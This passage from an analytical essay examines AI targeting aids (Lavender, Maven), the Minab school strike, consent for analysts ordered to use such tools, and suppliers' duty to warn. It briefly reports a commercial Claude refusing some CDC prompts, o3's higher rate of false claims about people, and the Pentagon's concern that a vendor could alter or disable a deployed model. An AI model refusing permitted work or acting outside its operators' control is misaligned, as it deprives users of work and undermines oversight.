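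Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Abraham's sources had given a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant. The military acknowledged changing its rules and maintained that its strikes were lawful. The investigation dealt mainly with limits on civilian deaths, so it does not establish how long personnel spent reviewing each name.

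A February 2025 Associated Press investigation, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, contains better evidence about review. An unnamed Israeli intelligence officer said the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles was a spreadsheet called "finals", which listed at least 1,000 school pupils due to sit exams. He also described a machine translation that confused the Arabic word for the grip of a grenade launcher with the word for a payment. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, and the officer caught it because he happened to be there. Both errors were obvious to an Arabic reader who opened the original file, but a reviewer with 20 seconds per name would not open it.

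This evidence does not show how many people died because Lavender was wrong. Israel has not published a list of the strikes that began with a Lavender recommendation. The limit allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so many bystanders would have died even if every name had been correct. Accounts from six officers also cannot establish how every unit worked throughout the war.

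### The pace of the war against Iran

American forces had struck 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March 2026, the twelfth day of the campaign, according to official figures in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones. These totals imply about 460 targets a day up to 11 March and about 290 a day after that. An Israeli military official told the Post that Israel had separately made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March.

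Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, found that the opening days of the Iran campaign covered more targets than the start of any other recent American or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza. As The Intercept (2026) reported, Airwars cautioned that the number of targets does not by itself predict the rate of civilian harm.

Unnamed people told the Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during planning. A former senior defence official told the paper that the United States had been drawing up target lists for a war with Iran for decades, which suggests that many of the targets were identified before the software existed.

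### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz, stood on land that was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. The evidence for the change of use is public and does not depend on anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were taken down and three public entrances were opened. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, with play markings on the ground. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

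Unnamed officials told reporters that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the main target database. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the finding did not reach enough of the other staffs and agencies. People who developed targets did not know about it.

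The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The planned replacement, a more automated system called MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO had already pointed to long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the current one. American staff reviewed the Minab site several more times after 2019, but nobody updated its entry.

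It is unclear which agency was responsible for updating the Minab entry. Each entry has an agency assigned to keep it current, and a person familiar with the process told the Post that for Minab this was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of CENTCOM, which ran the campaign. Many DIA analysts also work inside CENTCOM, and the person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them.

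The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But images of that age would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or perhaps the school was visible and nobody recognised it. Newer images would solve only the first problem, so the difference matters for training.

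Before the war, the DIA passed the site to CENTCOM labeled as military, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times. CENTCOM officers then drew up the coordinates. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators had not yet established why this check was not done. Officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

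### The checks that commanders could skip

Commanders had several chances to find the mistake, and the most direct was a warning. CNN's sources said critical databases carried alerts that the intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead regardless. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the claim). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were inside the Pentagon's target-development platform and came with a request that staff verify the intelligence again. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this.

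Target vetting would have been another chance. It is optional under American targeting doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started the vetting process. Three people familiar with the procedure told the Post that older targets may not have been checked again.

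CENTCOM's civilian-harm specialists, whose work includes mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, might also have noticed the school. Their review was optional too, although it had become routine. Officials told Bloomberg that no specialist looked at Minab, partly because CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. ProPublica reported that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

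The cuts also affected the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the centre stopped updating the lists after Hegseth reduced its staff. But the lists were already out of date when Bryant worked there, so even a full staff might not have found this school in time.

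### The strike and its toll

On the morning of 28 February, staff at the school heard that the war had begun and called parents to come and collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, but one father told the Post he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not determine how many munitions hit the school itself.

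Counts of the dead differ, and each has its own origin:

- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that the strike killed at least 175 people.
- Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, according to the Associated Press. Cohen, however, attributes to state media a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.
- Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates the total at between 157 and 168.
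- Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The Airwars count is the best documented because researchers matched it to identified people. But they worked from open sources and could not visit the site. Iran had shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and families were afraid to speak.

### The inquiry

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In July he told Fox News that an American mistake was possible, but that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

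CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the full investigation, and a general from outside the command led it. Lawmakers say the general submitted a report in April and CENTCOM has held it since. An official told CNN that the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the work had been almost complete for several months. They described a series of smaller, preventable failures, including the old intelligence, the rush to finalise targets, the missing civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on Maven. No one outside the government can check this summary against the report.

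Meanwhile, staff were still choosing targets. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the material could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. They also said that as of early July nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike. A US official replied that the outside investigation replaced that review. One source suspected that the review wasn't ordered because the DIA's director had lost his job after the agency's review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 contradicted the president.

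Congress has pressed the Pentagon to publish its report on the Iran school strike. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Twenty-five senators then demanded the complete investigation by 20 July, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The House and Senate drafts of the next defence bill both contain language meant to force the report's release. Hegseth has said that the Pentagon will release it "when the appropriate time is right". In October his advisers told some personnel that it would not be released before the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story.

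The elections have passed, and there is no sign of the report. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, wrote that the reasons for the strike remained undisclosed. The site is a weak source, but no later account contradicts it. None of the accounts mentions anyone being disciplined, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has been while the report is secret.

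In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify its target in the Minab strike, a failure that "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike, and another that killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. The mission's report is not binding, and criminal liability is a separate question.

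### Was the software to blame?

Officials first attributed the strike to human error. In March, they told The New York Times that investigators had examined AI models and data-processing programs and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials. What is known about the database supports this view. People entered the site as a military facility and failed to correct the entry. A similar mistake led to the Belgrade embassy bombing long before Maven existed.

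Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet faster than any analyst. A function that Palantir added to Maven after the strike gives this some support. It re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. But CENTCOM did not have this function in February, when Maven already combined many sources of data and the school still came out as a recommended target.

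The September accounts complicate the official explanation. The officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people who knew the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from what its contract provides.

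If the officials are right, some of the staff made an error of omission, since they missed a problem that the software did not flag. They seem to have believed that Maven checked for old data, which would have given them less reason to check for it themselves. A plain statement of what Maven did not check might have corrected this belief, but neither a good label nor an accurate model would have.

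This account and CNN's could both be true if they describe different staff at different points in the chain. If the target-development platform warned that the intelligence was old, the people who expected Maven to flag such problems either never saw the warnings or were not the ones who overrode them. The investigators interviewed those involved and presumably know which is true.

### Did the tempo matter?

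Even if people made the original error, software may have made it harder to catch. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and officials told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Without it, staff could not have prepared more than 1,000 targets for one day so quickly. They would have had to choose among them, and somebody might have looked at Minab again. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike also left less time to finalise the list.

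One reply is that the school was next to a base of the Guards' navy, which was high on CENTCOM's list, so a campaign of 200 targets might have included it too. The demand for speed also came from political leaders, who could have asked for the same thing with older tools and a larger staff. On this view, the shortage of people able to check targets was older than the software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

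The argument from tempo is still strong for a target that had been on file for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished between hitting targets found during combat and rushing to hit planned ones, "especially when the operations are launched by choice". Checking the targets was not an impossible amount of work either. If it took an hour per target to look at a current image and search for the site online, 25 analysts could have covered 1,000 targets in a forty-hour week. That estimate is only illustrative, but the administration spent weeks planning the war, according to the senators' letter.

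Minab is the clearest known example of correlated error, because the software and the people reviewing its output relied on the same wrong entry. The 2019 note had the independent information the reviewers needed, but it was in a tool they did not use. Checking a public map for ten minutes might have helped a reviewer more than spending another hour in Maven.

However, the published accounts do not show who opened the Minab entry in Maven, how long that person spent on it, or whether anyone had doubts and kept quiet. They also do not show whether CENTCOM ordered its staff to use Maven for this work, or what would have happened to someone who asked for more time. One strike is also not enough to estimate an error rate. Minab became known because so many children died there, and a strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed in the database as an arms depot would probably never have led to an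 inquiry.

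## Does it matter that users have not consented?

No account of the targeting in Gaza or Iran mentions anyone asking the staff whether they agreed to work with the software, and armed forces seldom ask that about any equipment. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor who operates on a competent adult without informed consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Some military ethicists think that service members who work closely with AI have a similar claim to informed consent. The strength of that claim depends on what consent protects and whether a decision aid threatens it.

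### The four conditions

King's College London and Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, produced a set of ethics cards to start discussion among teams that develop AI for the ministry. One card, *What does "informed consent" mean?*, sets out the four conditions that bioethicists require for valid consent and applies them to service members in human-machine teams. It focuses on augmentation, technology that changes what a person's body or mind can do, so its points need some adapting for an analyst at a desk. The cards have no legal force, and JSP 936 still requires project teams to do an ethical risk assessment.

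Capacity to consent is the ability to understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. Doctors presume that adults have it, although a person may have it for a simple decision and lack it for a complicated one. A trained analyst has the capacity to consent to using a decision aid. She might lack it at the end of a night shift, but anyone who wanted her consent could ask during training.

Information means everything a reasonable person would need to know before deciding, including how well anyone understands the risks. A patient can consent to a new treatment with unknown effects if the doctor says they are unknown and has good reason to expect more benefit than harm. So the analyst would need to know whether anyone had measured Maven's error rate for her region and the current version, but not the exact rate. Nothing published suggests that users routinely learn this. The card accepts that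 secrecy may limit what service members can know, but treats telling them as the default. Secrecy is also a weaker excuse for not telling analysts than for not telling the public, since an analyst who handles secret nominations already has a clearance.

Understanding is a separate condition because people can receive information without taking it in. Doctors often check understanding by asking patients to repeat an explanation in their own words. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike. A trainer who had asked them to explain what the software checked would probably have discovered the mistake quickly.

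Voluntariness is the hardest condition to define. A mobster's threat plainly invalidates consent, but according to the card, it is less clear whether a manager does so by telling an employee to get vaccinated or be fired. A commander can apply more pressure than a manager because disobeying a commander is a crime. The card also warns that people may feel unable to refuse a commander even when the commander has offered them a real choice. An analyst who likes Maven still has not consented to it if nobody would have accepted a refusal.

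Consent must be voluntary, so an order to use a decision aid always rules it out, however good the tool is. Personnel usually also lack the information they would need to consent, but an armed force could provide it, and check that they understand it, without withdrawing the order.

### Research and operations

American law prevents the military from ordering people into experiments. Section 980 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects*, bars the Defense Department from funding research on a human subject who has not given informed consent in advance. The defence secretary can waive this requirement only for a project that advances a medical product the forces need and that may directly benefit the subject. A targeting aid is not a medical product, so if the analyst's work in Maven counted as an experiment on her, the secretary could not waive the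 requirement for her consent under this section.

The department's detailed rules, in Instruction 3216.02, also protect service members from pressure from their superiors. According to the checklist *DoDI 3216.02 Requirements*, supervisors and others in the chain of command may not be present when researchers recruit service members and ask for their consent. Florida Atlantic University's *Investigator Guidance Additional DoD Obligations* (2022) says officers may not influence their subordinates' decisions. An order to take part would defeat the purpose of both rules.

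Fielding a tool usually falls outside these protections because its purpose is not research. The instruction follows the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A headquarters adopts Maven to process targets. The Common Rule also excludes authorised operational activities that support defence and intelligence missions, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify.

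Under the Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), which reprints the instruction with the service's own additions, research on people keeps its protections whatever its budget line or secrecy, even if the programme behind it does not count as research for other purposes. Calling something a fielding programme therefore does not settle whether those protections apply. The Pentagon amended the instruction again in July 2025, according to Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, so some details may have changed.

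The distinction produces odd results. The West Point cadets could ignore the invitation to a short online experiment, and many did, but an analyst whose answers may lead to air strikes is ordered to use the decision aid.

Learning from live use makes the line harder to draw. Because of Hegseth's push for speed, American forces will learn some things about a tool only after they have issued it. Much of this is ordinary. Soldiers have always reported faults in new trucks, and nobody asks for their consent first.

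Using data without consent is less ordinary when the data describe the user. If a vendor records which nominations each analyst rejects and how long she takes, then redesigns the screen to speed her up, the department could reasonably call this product improvement. If an Army laboratory tried two screen designs in randomly chosen headquarters and published its findings about human judgment, it would be doing research and would need the analysts' consent, even though their experience might be the same in both cases.

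The rules therefore make it harder to test a tool carefully than to roll it out untested. An officer who wants to give a new tool to half his analysts and compare the results may need volunteers and approval from an ethics board, but he needs only an order to give it to all of them. Doctors have long complained of a similar inconsistency in medicine. Compulsion itself would also be hard to study, because participants would first have to consent to being compelled.

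Asking for consent at every rollout would solve this but would be impractical, because armed forces change their equipment constantly. It would make more sense to simplify approval for low-risk comparison studies, and to require written notice and independent monitoring when a force issues an immature tool to thousands of people. Congress already requires consent or notice for some drugs given to troops outside research.

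### The anthrax vaccine

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule that let its commissioner waive consent when troops in combat needed unapproved drugs, on the grounds that asking them might not be feasible. After the war, some people suspected that such drugs had contributed to unexplained illnesses among veterans. FDA (1999) revoked the rule, partly because of the military's record during the war.

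Congress had by then written stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 1107*, which Congress passed in 1997 and tightened in 1998, covers experimental drugs and drugs that the military uses for a purpose outside their approved labelling. Before the first dose, service members must receive written notice that includes the reasons for using the drug and its possible side effects. Only the president can waive the consent requirement, and only for a particular military operation. Since 2004 the president has also had to find in writing that asking for consent is not in the interests of national security. A 1999 executive order allows waivers only when absolutely necessary, and each one expires within a year.

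In 1998 the Pentagon began vaccinating its forces against anthrax without their consent or a waiver of the consent requirement. It held that it needed neither because the vaccine had been licensed since 1970. The main trial had covered about 1,200 workers at goat-hair mills. It showed good protection against skin anthrax but included too few cases of inhaled anthrax, the form a biological weapon would cause, to measure any effect. The Army had stated in a 1995 plan that the licence did not cover the exposure expected in biological warfare. In 1996 the manufacturer applied to the FDA for permission to study the vaccine, hoping to add inhaled anthrax to the label.

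By December 2003 more than 900,000 service members had received anthrax shots, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Judge stops anthrax vaccine mandate*. The Pentagon acknowledged that hundreds of others had been punished or discharged for refusing. Stars and Stripes' *Refusing anthrax shot means disobeying order* describes three convictions on Okinawa in early 2001. One of those convicted, a 21-year-old Navy construction worker, lost two pay grades and received 60 days' confinement.

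In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), six people who had been ordered to take the anthrax vaccine, some of them civilian employees, sued the government. Three had already complied. Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the FDA had never formally decided whether the vaccine's licence covered inhaled anthrax, and concluded that it was unapproved for that use. He ordered the Pentagon to stop vaccinating people without their consent or a presidential waiver. Without one or the other, he wrote, the country could not demand that its forces "serve as guinea pigs for experimental drugs". The government had argued that serious side effects were rare, with 105 cases among more than 830,000 recipients, but Sullivan held that vaccinating someone without consent or a waiver was an irreparable harm in itself. He added that the government could ask the president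 for a waiver if the threat was urgent.

Within days the FDA issued a rule that classified the vaccine as safe and effective against inhaled anthrax. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (D.D.C. 2004), Sullivan called the timing "arguably highly suspicious". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*, he suspended his order in January 2004, then threw out the FDA's rule that October and barred compulsory vaccination until the agency had classified the vaccine properly. In April 2005 he allowed the military to offer it to volunteers under emergency rules. The FDA issued a new classification in December 2005. Two months later, the D.C. Circuit held in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2006) that the new classification had dissolved the injunction, so it never decided whether the programme had been illegal.

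Sullivan's rulings did not help people who had refused. In August 2000 Specialist Andrew Kisala disobeyed a direct order from his battalion commander to take the vaccine, and a military judge sentenced him to confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld his conviction in *United States v. Kisala* (2006). It presumed that the order was lawful, gave great weight to the FDA's view and held that Kisala had not shown that the 1970 licence was wrong or had been withdrawn. It also noted that Sullivan had not considered the presumption of lawfulness.

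The same court followed that reasoning in *United States v. Rose* (2006). In *Mazares v. Navy*, an administrative judge approved the removal of civilian Navy employees who had refused the vaccine.

Sullivan and the military judges disagreed about the same vaccine licence, largely because they placed the burden of proof differently. Plaintiffs who had obeyed the order and then sued were covered by an injunction, while Kisala lost his career for refusing. The military court did not have to decide whether a soldier may refuse a drug he can prove is unapproved, so that question is still open.

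### Where the comparison breaks

A mandatory vaccine enters the recipient's body and cannot be removed. Sullivan counted bodily integrity among the most important public interests at stake. A decision aid does not enter the analyst's body, and its worst errors kill people she will never meet. The vaccine comparison would fit brain implants much better. In the essay collection *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), Jonathan Moreno and colleagues discuss AI devices that connect directly to soldiers' brains and could damage their mental and physical health.

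The law on consent to military drugs also applies poorly to decision aids. Section 1107 relies on an outside agency, the FDA, to decide which uses of a drug are approved. No such agency decides whether a targeting aid is fit for a new region, and the official who accepts its residual risk belongs to the same department that wants to use it. The plaintiffs could also sue because the law treated an injection without consent as an injury, which no statute does for the use of software. Sullivan was willing to hear their case partly because the order came from the Pentagon and none of them was in the field. An order given by a headquarters during a war would be harder to challenge.

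Still, users have something of their own at stake. An analyst whose name is on an approval may be blamed if it later proves disastrous. Users may also suffer moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow when people do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. An analyst who accepted the aid's label for a building and then learned from the news that it was a school would clearly be at risk of this.

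Nobody appears to have measured moral injury among targeting staff who use AI, so we can only guess how common it is and whether the software makes it more or less likely. The cadets who felt less responsible when they worked with an AI might suffer less, at least at first. But someone who spent 20 seconds checking a name would find it hard to tell herself afterwards that she did all she could.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describe a slower kind of harm in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, which they call moral deskilling. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire good judgment by exercising it. An officer who keeps deferring to software under time pressure may lose the habit of noticing what matters morally in a situation, even if the software improves the results. They do not oppose using AI, and they think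 an officer who routinely ignored a useful tool would lack prudence.

Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements of declining judgment. In the collection edited by Lucas and his co-editors, Sigurd Hovd argues that ethical deskilling most likely comes from institutions rather than machines. That seems right for mandatory tools. If a headquarters gives an analyst twelve minutes for each nomination, she will get little practice in deliberating, with or without Maven.

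### What enlistment covers

The simplest defence of mandatory use is that service members agreed to it when they joined. By enlisting, they accepted that others would decide where they live, what they do each day and whether they go to war. Since they also accepted the risk of being shot, it would be strange if they could object to using a piece of software.

This is a good argument about authority. No armed force could function if each new radio or map system required fresh consent, and recruits know that they will have to use equipment they did not choose. It does not matter much that an officer who joined in 2010 could not have foreseen Maven, since he could not have foreseen his postings either.

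But enlistment is poor evidence of informed consent. A patient can withdraw consent before the next treatment, whereas a soldier generally has to serve out their term. Israel and Ukraine also conscript many of their soldiers. Neither Section 980 nor Section 1107 treats joining the armed forces as agreement to experiments or unapproved drugs. The King's College card suggests telling recruits in general terms that augmentation is possible, and recruiters could easily say the same about AI tools.

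Enlistment supports the view that ordering someone to use a decision aid is not wrong merely because she did not consent to it. But enlistment does not show that the aid is good enough to use, or that her superiors may keep its faults from her.

### The least restrictive order

According to the King's College card, an armed force that limits its members' autonomy should choose the least restrictive means. Under this principle, a commander should not order personnel to use a decision aid if a narrower order would achieve the same purpose. If the tool is immature, the commander might start with volunteers or keep the older method available. The commander might also move someone with a serious moral objection to other work, as the German court required in Pfaff's case.

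Commanders have a reasonable case for requiring everyone to use a shared system. If a few Marine units had kept filing situation reports the old way, they would have defeated the purpose of a common application. Running two systems also requires extra money and training time. A trial with volunteers could also make a tool look better than it would be in general use, because people who like new software may forgive its faults or work around them.

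These replies justify ordering people to open the system, but not ordering them to accept its output, setting a quota that leaves no time to check it, or removing every other source of information. Lavender's users said they had to treat its findings as orders, a restriction far beyond anything a common database requires.

The principle's requirements also change over time. A narrow rollout is easiest to justify in the first months, when a force knows least about the tool's mistakes, and harder once there is good evidence that the tool works better than the old method. The least restrictive means might then include ordering analysts to use it, since civilians would be worse off if analysts opted out.

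### Consent and the people under the yellow box

A harsher objection is that the focus on users is misplaced. The children in Minab did not consent to anything, and no analyst could have consented for them. Even if every member of CENTCOM's staff had volunteered to use Maven after a full briefing on its error rates, the database would still have listed the school as a military site.

The objection refutes the view that willing users make a tool acceptable. It supports an accuracy standard that users cannot waive, set according to the danger to other people. A consent form could do harm if a commander later used it to argue that the analyst knew the risks and accepted them.

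The users' position still matters. Their blame and distress are real, although far smaller than the harm to people who die. Some of the conditions of consent also protect civilians directly. An analyst who understands that Maven does not check the age of its data is more likely to look for a newer image, even if she had no choice about using Maven. She cannot accept a risk on behalf of strangers, but she can refuse to pass on a doubtful target nomination to protect them. Her refusal may not save them if someone else later approves the target.

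### Information, review and a way to object

The most workable position is to give up consent but keep the protections that usually come with it. The King's College card treats informed consent as a set of elements that an organisation can promote separately. Where real consent is infeasible, it recommends giving service members as much information as possible and involving them in the decision.

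The rules on unapproved drugs offer a fairly complete model of safeguards, which apply even when the president has waived consent. The troops still get written notice. The defence secretary must personally request the waiver, and the president must sign the decision. The Pentagon's inspector general and the FDA monitor what happens, and renewal requires an updated request that identifies any new information. For a decision aid, an armed force could similarly require notice before first use, a named official who answers for the order, outside monitoring and an end date. What the notice should contain and who should write it are questions about the duty to warn.

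Such a system can fail if the department decides for itself what the rule covers. The Pentagon ran the anthrax programme for more than five years without the notices or the waiver because it had decided that the vaccine was outside the rule. A department that could classify its own software as mature would face the same temptation, so someone outside the programme would have to make that judgment.

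Information can also make things worse for the person who receives it. The Israeli officers knew Lavender's error rate and still passed its names on. An analyst who is told about a tool's faults but has no time or authority to act on them may bear more of the blame and face a greater risk of moral injury. Personnel who are given this information therefore also need a way to object. At a minimum, an objection should delay a non-urgent nomination until someone with different information has reviewed it.

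An armed force can justify ordering people to use a decision aid if these conditions are in place. Otherwise, it makes users responsible for judgments they had no fair chance to make. The conditions will slow a headquarters down, and commanders may object to this, but the delay will be much smaller in air defence if users have the right to hold up a nomination only when the target can wait.

Congress has also treated telling people they may refuse as separate from obtaining their consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency use products* (2010), people who receive a medical product under an emergency authorisation must be told that they can decline it, and only the president can waive that requirement for the armed forces. An analyst ordered to use Maven cannot decline it, but she can reject anything it proposes. The order could include a sentence stating this, and add that she may ask for more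 time.

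## Who has a duty to warn about known faults?

A notice that lets analysts reject the software's findings is of little use unless it also identifies which findings to doubt. Nobody knows all of a decision aid's faults. The company that trained the model has seen how it fails in general tests, and the armed force has seen how it handles secret data. An analyst may be the only person who knows that it labelled a bus depot as a barracks. A duty to warn is an obligation to pass such knowledge to the people who are in danger or could prevent the harm.

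### Boyle and the supplier

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned inside. His father sued the manufacturer, part of United Technologies, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that federal law can block such a claim. A supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can show that

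- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment conformed to them, and
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, explained that without the condition on warnings, the defence would give contractors a reason to hide dangers from the government, because they might lose the contract if they disclosed a danger and would not be liable if they hid it. The dissenters objected that the majority had created an immunity that contractors had failed to get from Congress.

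Under *Boyle*, a supplier that does not warn of a known danger loses a defence if it is sued, but the case itself does not require a warning. Lower courts have generally read "known" as actual knowledge, so a company need not warn of a danger it should have discovered but did not in order to keep the defence.

That rule suits a helicopter better than a language model. An engineer can work out from a drawing of the hatch what will happen under water, but no one can inspect a language model and predict how it will summarise a garbled intercept. Developers learn a model's faults mainly by testing, so a company that tested little would have little to disclose. But a developer that has never tested its model on Persian intercepts knows that it hasn't. A court could reasonably treat that gap as a danger known to the supplier, though *Boyle* does not settle the point.

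A supplier of commercial AI may also fail the condition on specifications. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no real interest in which way the helicopters' hatches open, because no official chose that feature. A chatbot that the Pentagon buys within 30 days of its public release looks much like those helicopters. Maven is a harder case, since the department has had a large say in how it works.

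Lawsuits put the least pressure on suppliers when their products are used in combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 against companies that built the Aegis system. The court held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force. If courts took the same view of a targeting aid, a supplier who hid a fault would have little to fear from lawsuits by the families of people killed in a strike.

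### What system cards tell a military customer

Developers of the leading models publish system cards, which accompany new models and report how they did in tests. The cards are probably the closest thing to a supplier's warning that the public can read. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false information on 33 percent of a set of questions about people, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, so it got more right and more wrong.

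An intelligence staff could use that warning, because it shows that a newer model may invent more about people than the one it replaces. But the questions were about publicly available facts, so an analyst could not tell from the figure how often a summary of intercepts names the wrong person.

A card may also describe a different version from the one the analyst uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can intervene when they detect harmful activity. The version for national security users, Claude Gov, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, and it refused some of the agency's prompts.

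The same order shows how little a developer may learn after delivery. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or alter a deployed model. The department and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that mimic real tasks, and Anthropic answers their questions. If a fault appears only in classified use, the government knows about it but the supplier does not. This is the reverse of the situation in *Boyle*. The supplier will then repeat the fault in its next model unless someone tells it.

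### When a supplier forbids a use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when the company went beyond warning and refused to permit some uses of its model. During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither ban covers an analyst who reviews target nominations herself, so the dispute mostly concerned uses other than decision aids.

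Anthropic warned the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company also gave non-technical reasons, arguing that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance and that dropping the limits would contradict its values. It offered to help move the department to another supplier.

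The Pentagon's case was about control. Emil Michael, its research chief, wrote in a March memo that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that this party might alter or disable the model during operations. He later said that Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the department's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses. The case also raises a serious safety point, because a commander who relies on a tool needs to know beforehand what it will refuse to do.

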